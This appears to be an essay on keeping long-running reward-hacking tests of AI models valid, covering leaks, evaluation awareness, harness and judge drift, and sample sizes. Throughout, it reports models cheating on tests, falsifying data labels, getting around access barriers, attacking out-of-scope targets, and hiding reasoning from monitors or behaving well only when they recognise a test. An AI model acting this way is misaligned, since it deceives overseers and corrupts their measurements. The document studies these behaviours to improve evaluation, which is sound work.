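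About 18 months passed between the benchmark's release and this announcement. Such a delay is a problem for a series that compares generations, because nobody can say when the scores stopped being valid. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

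### What each check can miss

The simplest checks are to give a model the first half of a task file and ask it to continue, or to ask it for the benchmark's canary string. A model that reproduces this long random string has almost certainly seen it, though perhaps on a web page that quoted it without any of the tasks.

A model that can't recite a test may still have been trained on it. It may have learned from the text without being able to repeat it, or its developer may have trained it not to recite. Reinforcement learning on the test is especially hard to detect this way, because it usually strengthens the model's own actions, not its memory of the instructions. For example, a model could learn to leave a certain log file alone without being able to quote any of the task.

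Recitation checks can also raise false alarms when the model guesses well or the tester gives too many hints. Running the same check on tasks that nobody outside the project has seen shows how often this happens. But each check exposes part of a task, so maintainers should run them mostly on public tasks and on only a few semi-private ones.

A model's behaviour during the test may also reveal a leak. The maintainers can give each planted file a random name and check whether a model opens the file before its name has appeared in the model's input. This check requires no extra runs, but it detects a leak only if the model uses a name it has memorised.

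Statistical membership tests look for signs of memorization that don't appear in a model's answers. Testers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the text of the real task than to similar versions. Suppose the maintainers write ten equally natural versions of each of 30 tasks and randomly choose one version of each for the test. A model that has never seen the tasks should rank the chosen version first for about three of the 30, and has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of doing so for ten or more.

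The random choice is important because the model might otherwise prefer the chosen versions for their style. This check works best on models with open weights, since developers of closed models often don't reveal the necessary probabilities. Like recitation, it can detect exposure to a text but not training against an exploit.

Maintainers can check for a leak by comparing a model's hack rates on public tasks and their private twins. They write tasks in pairs that share a design and an exploit but differ in their details, and publish one at random from each pair. If a new model hacks less on the public tasks, a leak is a likely explanation. Testing models that predate publication shows whether hack rates on the two sets differed from the start.

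Twins need a large pool of tasks, about 290 in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, or somewhat fewer if the maintainers compare results within pairs. Twins also fail if the private half has leaked, or if the developer has trained the model to avoid that kind of exploit wherever it appears.

The maintainers can also compare old tasks with new ones of the same design. A task written after a model finished training can't have leaked into its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that the company built after Astra's training. In one, an agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error and should not look for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 19%. Leakage of these tasks can't explain Astra's lower rate, although Astra may have trained on similar situations.

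New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, even if the writers follow the same instructions. Researchers can estimate this difference by running both sets on an older model that has seen neither.

### How a leak changes the hack rate

In a capability test, leaked test material nearly always raises the score. Its effect on a hack rate is harder to interpret, because a leaked answer lowers the rate, a leaked exploit raises it, and training against the exploit may lower it on this test only. When the model writes a leaked answer from memory, the run also looks like honest work.

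Maintainers can tell these cases apart by writing four versions of each task, one for each combination of original or changed answer and original or changed exploit. In an invented example, honest work fails 80% of the time, the model finds the exploit half the time, and it uses half of the exploits it finds, so the rough formula gives a hack rate of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Suppose a leaked answer cuts the failure rate to 20%, a leaked exploit raises discovery to 100%, and training against the exploit cuts its use, once found, to one in eight.

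| What changed | Original task | New answer, old exploit | Old answer, new exploit | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The answer leaked | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| The exploit leaked | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The answer and the exploit leaked | 10% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Training against this exploit | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Less willingness to cheat anywhere | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

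A leaked answer, narrow training and a real improvement all give a rate of 5% on the original task, but results on the other versions distinguish them. The new exploit has to be of a different kind, because a model trained to ignore one answer file will probably ignore a renamed copy too. Real results would be noisier than these, and several of the changes could happen at once.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and all four versions look equally like tests, its hack rate falls on all of them. A real improvement would produce the same pattern, so detecting evaluation awareness requires other evidence.

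### How evaluation awareness has changed

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought. By this measure, awareness has risen across recent OpenAI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 27.7% of samples from GPT-5.5 and 41.1% from GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo has no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because it couldn't read that model's reasoning.

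Evaluation awareness seems to have kept rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi concludes that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That is a sensible assumption for anyone designing a test that has to last for years, though a few data points can't establish it.

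OpenAI also measured test awareness on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue it, with another language model simulating the tools. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. Astra's rate is far below the one Apollo found, probably because these tasks came from real work.

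None of these figures capture test awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make the reasoning disproportionately short. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitors in some tests. If a later generation mentions tests less often, it may notice them less often, or it may notice them just as often without saying so.

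Studies also differ in what they count as awareness. Many CheatBench prompts openly describe the task as an assessment of the agent's ability. Just before opening a colleague's protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using them would misrepresent its capabilities "in this evaluation". This shows that it recognised the test, but not that it suspected a test of its honesty. For a reward hacking test, suspicion that the exploit is bait matters more than general awareness of being tested, and maintainers should count the two separately.

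### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, and cites work on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This makes falling rates of misbehaviour harder to interpret. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3. A reader would need to know how often each model recognised the test before treating this as an improvement in character.

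In CheatBench, agents cheated more often in runs where they suspected or stated that the environment was testing their honesty. Phan and colleagues required a supporting quotation for each of these runs, and found cheating in 74.6% of them, compared with 62.3% of the others.

The difference in hack rates that Phan and colleagues observed doesn't settle whether awareness lowers the rate, because the group with the lower rate includes agents that suspected a trap without saying so. If some of those agents behaved well because of their suspicion, they would have contributed to the difference.

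The comparison may also reflect which runs found the planted clue. Suppose that 100 of 200 runs never find it, so they neither cheat nor mention a trap. Of the other 100, half voice suspicion and cheat 60% of the time, while the other half voice none and cheat 80% of the time. Among runs that found the clue, the suspicious ones cheat less often. But across all 200 runs, the suspicious ones cheat more often, in 30 of 50 runs (60%) compared with 40 of the other 150 (27%). A fair comparison would use only runs that found the clue, and would compare the same model on the same task.

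In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra falsified data as often as Sol when it did not recognise the test, and never when it did, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. Even at maximum effort, it mentioned being tested at only about half that rate. Either Astra recognised the test in nearly every run and usually did not mention it, or some other difference between the models also lowered the rate of falsification. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra had shown awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing.

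Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In simulated security tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the results would overstate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models took out-of-scope actions after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. Evaluators therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a test's hack rate too low.

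A more direct method is to add or remove a cue and compare behaviour on otherwise identical tasks. CheatBench did something close to this. Phan and colleagues suggest that a ban on cheating can signal that someone is checking for it, which might explain why "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's score to 2.8%. But reminding Astra to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, without mentioning cheating, reduced the score almost as far, to 4.2%. This suggests that Astra was mostly responding to clearer instructions. However, the reminder could also have made Astra suspect a test, so a better experiment would vary signs of a test that give no information about what is allowed.

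### Realistic tasks and comparison with real use

The most obvious response is to make the test harder to recognise, for example by building tasks from real work. OpenAI checked the realism of its replayed coding tasks by showing GPT-5.6 Sol an original run and a simulated one and asking which was real. The model chose the run with GPT-6 Astra 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was good but not perfect. Maintainers can use the same check before they freeze a test, although a later model may detect differences that today's judge misses.

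A frozen test also becomes less realistic with age. By 2029, an environment built in 2026 will contain old software and documents with old dates. Setting the computer's clock back only partly hides the environment's age, because a newer model's training data will cover later versions of the software. Real organisations use old software too, so tasks set in organisations that do should stay realistic for longer than tasks about the latest tools.

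When a model says it suspects it is being tested, some testing tools go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. This helps find failures, but it gives each model a different test, which makes comparisons between generations unreliable.

Maintainers can instead report results with and without the runs in which the model voiced awareness of being tested. OpenAI did this for severe flags, which mark behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the replayed tasks, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested. Voiced awareness therefore didn't produce the improvement. On Apollo's tests, the same method would discard up to half of Astra's runs, and the rest might not be typical.

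Behaviour in real use provides an independent check on test results. If the hack rate on a fixed test halves but similar behaviour stays just as common in ordinary work, it becomes more likely that the model has seen or recognised the test. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment, so it has the data for this comparison.

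The comparison is difficult because severe flags are so rare that it requires a very large sample. Astra had 34 in the 54,218 replayed tasks, and at that rate 300 runs would produce about 0.2 on average. Users also give newer models different work, with different opportunities to cheat. Replaying old conversations keeps the work the same but brings back the simulated tools, which a model might recognise. Monitors become less reliable if models reveal less in their reasoning. A model may also know that its developer monitors real use as well as tests.

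Outsiders don't have access to these conversations. A maintainer could ask each developer to run an agreed monitor on a random sample of them at every release and publish only the rate, but the maintainer would still have to trust the developer to choose the sample fairly.

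## Freezing the software and the judge, and keeping old models comparable

Even when the tasks stay secret and unchanged, changing the software that runs them or the judge that reads the results changes the measured hack rate. Both will change over several years, often because a supplier updates or withdraws something. The maintainers need to store enough with each measurement to repeat it later.

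| Component | What to store | How a change can move the hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Source code and exact version, including how it shortens long conversations | A model that loses its notes may fail at honest work, or forget an exploit it found |
| Tools | Each tool and its description | A better file search makes planted files easier to find |
| Container images (the packaged software a task runs in) | The finished images as well as the recipes for building them | Rebuilding from a recipe may install newer packages that open or close an exploit |
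| Network rules | Every address the agent can reach | A new opening may lead to published answers |
| Prompts | The full text, including the harness's own instructions | One sentence about cheating can change the rate several-fold |
| Token and time budgets | The limits, and how many runs hit them | Tighter limits make honest work fail more often |
| Model settings | Exact model version and reasoning effort | Models may hack more at high effort |
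| Attempts | The number per task and the counting rule | A 10% chance per run becomes 27% if a task counts after any hack in three independent runs |
| Judge | Model, prompt, transcript format and cut-off | A stricter judge finds more hacks in the same runs |

The same time limit allows more actions for a model served on faster hardware, so a limit on the number of actions is safer. Token limits have a similar problem, because different developers' models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

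### Two scores for one model on one day

The harness can have a large effect on a model's score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it on the same semi-private puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

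| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness also changed how much the effort setting mattered. Across effort settings, Astra's scores varied by 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 on the Provider Adapter. Even for this one model, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points could not convert scores from one harness to the other.

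TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol. The other 37.2 points of the reported gain came from switching harness.

A better harness could raise or lower a hack rate, and it is hard to predict which. A model that retains its earlier reasoning fails at honest work less often, so it has less reason to cheat, but it also retains details of any suspicious file it saw earlier, which could help it cheat. When CheatBench's agents switched to a common harness, some hack rates rose and others fell.

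### One fixed harness or each developer's own

A single fixed harness may handicap newer models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol kept having to work out the game again.

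OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and wants evaluators to use them. It benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that the effect is large. In a series of reward-hacking tests, an ageing harness could itself create a trend. If each new generation relies more on features that the harness lacks, honest attempts will fail more often than they should, and some of the extra failures may lead models to hack.

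A developer's own harness avoids this handicap, but it changes from one model to the next. If the developer adds an instruction not to read files outside the project folder, the hack rate may fall sharply even with the same model. Customers benefit from that, but the drop is weak evidence that training made the model less willing to cheat.

The maintainers should therefore run models in both the fixed harness and the developer's harness and publish the results as two series, as ARC Prize now does, with a label for each condition. The fixed harness gives the better comparison between models, and the developer's harness is closer to what customers use. When the two series disagree, the maintainers can run each model in both the old and the new version of the developer's harness.

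| | Developer's older harness | Developer's newer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 24% | 13% |
| Newer model | 23% | 12% |

Switching the harness changes the hack rate by 11 points, while switching the model changes it by only one. Testing each model only in the harness used at the time would combine these effects and show the rate falling by half, from 24% to 12%. The maintainers can separate the two effects only if they kept a copy of the older harness and both models still work with it.

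Running every task in both harnesses also sends the private tasks to developers' servers twice as often. It makes sense to use both harnesses on the public and semi-private tasks, but only the fixed one on the sealed tasks.

### When the judge's accuracy changes

A judge can drift even when its model and prompt stay the same, because the transcripts it reads change. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of reward hacking. In the main test, each judge read up to 5,021 examples from six public datasets and estimated the probability that each was a hack. Any estimate above 50% counted as an accusation.

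The judges differed greatly in how often they accused clean runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of them and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. The effect on a measured hack rate follows from a short formula, where *h* is the true rate, *T* is the share of hacks that the judge catches and *F* is the share of clean runs that it flags:

measured rate = *T* × *h* + *F* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose the true rate of reward hacking is 10% and both judges catch 90% of hacks. The measured rate would be 11% with the judge that has the lower false-alarm rate and 41% with the other. Switching judges partway through a series would therefore shift the measured rate by 30 percentage points, far more than any plausible change in the models would.

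The judges' accuracy also varied by dataset. Four of them were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two collections of long runs in which agents use tools, than on the other datasets. The share of hacks these four caught was also about 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, however, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in length, format, type of hack and labelling method, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap.

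The same thing could happen between model generations. If newer models produce longer runs and more elaborate exploits, a judge that used to catch 90% of hacks may catch only 65%. If the true rate stayed at 20% and the judge wrongly flagged 3% of clean runs in both generations, the measured rate would fall by about a quarter, from 20.4% to 15.4%.

Including the models' written reasoning in the transcripts can also change how well a judge performs. When Quan and colleagues removed it, one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, got better at separating hacks from clean runs, and the larger Qwen 3.5 Flash got slightly worse. This is a practical problem because developers differ in how much reasoning they reveal, and a developer may start hiding it between generations. The maintainers can judge every run without the reasoning for the main series, and use the reasoning only in a separate analysis.

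### Rejudging the whole archive

If maintainers keep an old judge, they miss the exploits it doesn't recognise. A new judge may find them, but its results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Maintainers can solve this by storing every transcript and running the new judge on all of them, back to the first measurement. In this invented example, they replace the judge when the third generation of models arrives.

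| Generation | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 3 | 15% | 26% |

The old judge's scores show a steady fall in reward hacking. Combining its first two results with the new judge's third result gives a sudden jump, from 18% to 26%. Rescoring the archived outputs with the new judge shows a slight rise, and the widening gap between the two columns suggests that the old judge was missing more and more reward hacking. The maintainers should publish both columns, in case the new judge is harsher on newer models.

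Rejudging needs no new runs, so it works even for models that no longer exist. The archive has to include the tool outputs and the files the agent left behind, since a later judge may need evidence that today's judge does not use. Sending the archive to a closed judge model exposes the private tasks to that model's developer. An open-weight judge run on the maintainers' own machines avoids this, and nobody can withdraw it.

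New exploits don't always require new rules. Luo and colleagues found that most new kinds of exploit in later models fitted their existing categories, and the rest still met the same three requirements for a violation. A fixed general rule with a growing list of examples is easier to apply across generations than a closed list of forbidden acts. But adding an example changes the judge's prompt, so it also calls for rejudging.

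Human verdicts on a sample of transcripts show whether a new judge is actually better. They also give estimates of *T* and *F*, which allow a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*)

For the judge that caught 65% of hacks, the corrected rate is (0.154 − 0.03) ÷ (0.65 − 0.03) = 20%, which matches the true rate. The sample must include runs from each new generation, because estimates from old transcripts would still show the judge catching 90% of hacks.

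Luo and colleagues' judges matched the human verdict in all 31 cases on which their two human reviewers agreed. With a sample this small, the judges' true error rate could still be as high as about 9%, and cases on which two people agree are probably easier than the rest.

### Measuring models before they disappear

Once a developer retires a closed model, outside evaluators can't rerun it. During the work on RH-Detect, Grok 4.1 Fast disappeared from the public API before Quan and colleagues had finished testing it on MALT. They had to report its results on the other datasets only and leave it out of the direct comparisons between judges.

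In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that training produced) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later tests possible in principle, but an outside group would still need Anthropic to put the old model back on a server. The maintainers could ask developers to agree in advance to do this for testing, perhaps once a year.

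Without such an agreement, the maintainers should measure every major model soon after release and again when the developer announces the model's retirement. The last measurement should include extra runs, because nobody can add more later. It is also the last chance to test the old model on any new harness or task set the maintainers are preparing.

### A reference model as a control

Maintainers can check whether the test has changed since last year by storing an open-weight reference model and rerunning it at every measurement. The model's weights are fixed, so it can't learn from leaked tasks, and its hack rate should stay the same apart from random variation if the test hasn't changed.

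In a hypothetical example, the reference model hacks in 22% of runs one year and 27% the next. If the difference is larger than chance explains, the test setup has changed. Perhaps an update to the harness made a planted file easier to find, or the judge has become stricter. A closed model tested in the same two years might have gone from 22% to 27% for the same reason, and without the reference model as a control, people would say the new generation cheats more.

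With 300 control runs in each year, a five-point difference between years could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that size requires about 1,160 runs a year if the runs are independent. Comparing the same tasks in both years reduces the number needed. The control runs don't expose any tasks to a developer.

The maintainers should put the old components back one at a time until the reference model returns to 22%. If the judge caused the change, rejudging the stored transcripts will show it without any new runs. Once the maintainers find the fault, they can repair it or measure its effect on the other models. They shouldn't subtract five points from every other model's result, because a change in the test setup can affect models very differently.

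The check needs more than one reference model, preferably two or three with different abilities and moderate hack rates. A model that almost never hacks can't reveal a change that lowers the rate, and a weak model may never reach the part of a task where the harness changed. The maintainers also need to store the software that runs the models, because a new version can slightly change their outputs. As these models age, the maintainers should add newer ones and run both sets together for several years.

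### What a school test learned about changing the measure

Maintainers sometimes have to change the test, for example when an operating system stops receiving security updates or they need to close an unplanned exploit. They can then do a bridge run, which tests the same models on the old and new versions. Suppose an older model hacks in 20% of runs on the old version and 26% on the new one. If its successor hacks in 24% of runs on the new version, the right comparison is with 26%, which shows a two-point fall, rather than with 20%, which would show a four-point rise.

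The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tracked the reading of American schoolchildren since 1971, learned the value of keeping test conditions fixed from its 1986 results, which showed large drops since 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials didn't believe the results. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, and other reading tests showed no similar decline. Officials considered faulty sampling, different questions and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing, but none of these explained the drop.

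The test had changed between the two years. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a government panel found the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and asked more background questions. The panel thought these changes had probably hurt weaker pupils. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and pointing to a move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

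NAEP's contractor, the Educational Testing Service, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. But *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) concluded that the effect of the other changes couldn't be estimated from the existing data, so NAEP had to give both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to students in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the results and attributed the apparent declines mainly to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. It also found a slight real decline at all three ages, followed by a recovery in 1988, so Chall may have been partly right.

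Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes a report on the 1986 NAEP reading results: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The report also recommended that NAEP use a new question in two consecutive assessments before counting it towards a trend.

NAEP noticed the problem only because the result was so implausible. A faulty result is much less likely to stand out in a reward hacking series, because after the large swings on SWE-bench Pro, readers may accept another one without suspecting the test. NAEP could also test new 9-year-olds in 1988, but the maintainers of an AI test may discover a break after the relevant models are no longer available.

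### Two trends instead of one

After the anomaly, NAEP split into a main test, which could adapt to new ideas about teaching, and a long-term trend test, which kept the same booklets and procedures, as Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The two also differ in content and in how students are selected, so their results aren't directly comparable. The long-term test still runs, and the National Assessment Governing Board's *Long-Term Trend Results to Be Released on June 10, 2026* (2026) announced new results for 9- and 13-year-olds.

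A reward hacking test could follow the same plan, with a frozen core to track the trend and a current section to cover new tools and exploits. But people may quote whichever section's score suits them.

An unchanged question can start to measure something else. Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain, which probably became easier because the subject was in the news, not because students knew more science. A correct answer was better evidence of scientific knowledge when NAEP first asked about acid rain in 1978 than it was ten years later. The same can happen with a planted exploit. Once developers have trained against the use of git history, a model that leaves it alone gives weaker evidence of general honesty.

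In 2004 NAEP had to update the long-term test too. It replaced outdated material, removed the audio tapes that paced students, and allowed accommodations for students with disabilities and those still learning English. NAEP randomly assigned students to the original or the revised test, according to NCES's *2004 Bridge Study*. About 14,000 students per subject took the original, according to NAEP. Nine-year-olds scored lower on the revised version, and the study attributed the differences between versions entirely to students whom the original test would have excluded. NAEP judged that the trend line could continue, as long as readers kept in mind the change in who was tested.

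Repairing a harness so that certain runs no longer crash can change an AI test's hack rate even though the models haven't changed, because the rate now includes runs, perhaps the longest ones, that the old version left out. The maintainers should therefore compare the runs that both versions can complete before they compare the totals.

Bridge runs are easier with models than with students. A student who takes both versions may do better on the second because of practice, which is why NAEP needed two random groups. A model without memory between runs can take both versions of every task, and comparing the results task by task removes much of the noise. The maintainers still need to test several models, since a change may affect one model differently from another.

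The next step depends on how much the two versions differ. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) describes three options for NAEP. It can continue the trend line if the two versions measure nearly the same thing, run two lines side by side for a few assessments if they are closely related, or start a new line if they are too different. The maintainer of an AI test should choose the cut-offs before seeing the results, to avoid keeping whichever line looks better. NAEP still uses bridge studies when it changes equipment, and the National Assessment Governing Board's *May 2026 General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026) mention plans for them for a change of testing device.

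### Two AI series that needed revision

*Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, revised METR's estimates of AI models' time horizons after METR enlarged its collection of tasks and moved to new evaluation software. METR re-estimated older models as well as recent ones. GPT-5's estimate, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 3 hours 34 minutes in the new version. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with a new estimate for its successor would have overstated the successor's progress by more than an hour because the test had changed.

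In March 2026 METR published another correction, this time to its statistical modelling, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Because the correction mostly affected recent models, it could change the trend as well as the level. The January table listed time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling about every 3.7 months. If the later figure fell by the full 20% and the earlier one didn't change, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

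A modelling error is much easier to repair than a change of tasks, because the maintainers can recalculate everything from stored results. To make this possible for a reward hacking test, they need to store the outcome of every run and the code that turns outcomes into published rates, rather than only a table of percentages.

When Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, Tier 4, its hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% on the original problems in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set.

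The errors can't explain a rise of this size. If they affected 42% of Tier 4, the same share as in the whole benchmark, about 21 of the original 50 problems were faulty. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 21 correctly, as well as the two or three it got credit for, it would have scored below 50%. But each problem in the new set is worth 2.3 percentage points, so the change of version alone could account for a small difference between two successive models.

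If only a problem's stored answer was wrong, the maintainers can mark the old responses again. If the problem's wording was wrong, they have to run the models again, which they can't do for retired models. If they remove a problem, they can recalculate every model's score without it.

This last step matters a lot in a test of reward hacking because models cheat far more on faulty tasks than on sound ones. In *EvilGenie*'s tests with the developers' own tools, GPT-5 hacked on 5 of 154 problems, or 3.2%. Without the nine ambiguous problems, it hacked on 1 of 145, or 0.7%. If the maintainers removed those nine for the next model but left GPT-5's published rate unchanged, a model that behaved exactly like GPT-5 would seem to hack less than a quarter as often as GPT-5.

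## What to do when models stop taking the easy exploits

A fixed test of reward hacking becomes harder to interpret once new models stop using its exploits. A hack rate near zero may mean models have become more trustworthy, but there are other explanations. The next generation also can't score much lower, so the test has little left to measure.

### Four explanations for a rate near zero

Suppose a model hacks in 30% of runs and its successor hacks in almost none, with the same tasks, harness and judge. The maintainers should first check the logs to make sure the successor came across the exploits. If it did, at least four explanations are possible:

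- The successor is less willing to cheat.
- It can now do the tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat.
- Its developer has trained it to avoid these particular exploits, one by one.
- It recognises the test and behaves well only while the test lasts.

Three further measurements can tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Harder task, same exploit | New kind of exploit | Similar work in real use |
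|---|---|---|---|
| Less willing to cheat | Stays near zero | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |
| Solves the tasks honestly | Rises | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |
| Trained against these exploits | Stays near zero | Rises | Stays near zero for these exploits |
| Recognises the test | Stays near zero | Stays near zero | Rises |

Making the tasks harder to solve honestly distinguishes honest success from the other three explanations. Offering a new kind of exploit distinguishes narrow training from lower willingness and from recognition of the test. Only behaviour in real use can distinguish lower willingness from recognition. In practice, several explanations may be partly true, and the rates will change less clearly than the table shows.

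A single measurement of reward hacking is easy to misread. When Cursor restricted access to published fixes, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each of two bug-fixing benchmarks, while Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 and 9.1 points. Cursor concludes that newer models hack far more. But a model loses no points if it looks up only fixes it could have written itself, so a small loss doesn't prove that the model rarely looked them up.

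The evidence on recognition is also hard to interpret. On Senior SWE-Bench, a software benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing it was in a benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI (2026) found that these signs tended to accompany a search for exploits, usually for an existing solution. In CheatBench, too, agents that voiced suspicion cheated more often. Neither result shows that awareness leads to hacking, because an agent already looking for hidden tests is more likely to mention them.

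### What zero hacks can rule out

Zero hacks in a small sample is weak evidence of a zero rate. The usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured in *n* runs is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

When *p* is zero, the interval has no width, as if the measurement were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this kind of interval on simulated data with known true values. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which both contained the true value about as often as they should in small samples.

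When a model commits no hacks in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its hack rate is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed violations on 96 passed tasks, which is compatible with a violation rate as high as 3.84 ÷ 99.84, or about 3.8% (one task in 26). To bring the upper end down to 1%, the maintainers would need 381 runs with no hacks.

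The interval also assumes that the judge catches every hack. If it catches only 65% of them, the upper end rises from 3.8% to 5.9%. The judge can also flag clean runs. If it flags 3% of them and the true hack rate is 1%, it will raise about three false alarms for every real hack. At such low rates, people need to check every flagged run and a sample of the others.

### How many runs a small difference needs

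Suppose one generation hacks in 4% of runs and the next in 1%. Before testing them, the maintainers can estimate how many runs they need to detect the difference. They usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, and a 5% significance level, which limits the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of runs per model is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 421

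*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, uses this kind of approximation and offers simulation as an alternative. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed here, because the better model would have only about four hacks in 421 runs. A standard correction for small counts raises the requirement to about 485 runs.

These figures assume the runs are independent, but repeated runs on one task usually aren't. If a task has an especially tempting exploit, a model may hack in all five runs, and the last four add little information. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Repeated runs count in full when the correlation is 0 and add nothing when it is 1.

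With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *r*, the number of runs required grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. For five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 421 | 421 |
| 2 | 316 | 632 |
| 5 | 253 | 1,263 |
| 10 | 232 | 2,316 |

Repeating tasks therefore reduces the number of private tasks needed but requires more runs. At this correlation, the test would need at least 211 tasks no matter how many times each was repeated. Thaman paid $5 to $50 per run on leading models, and at those prices 1,263 runs would cost roughly $6,000 to $63,000 per model.

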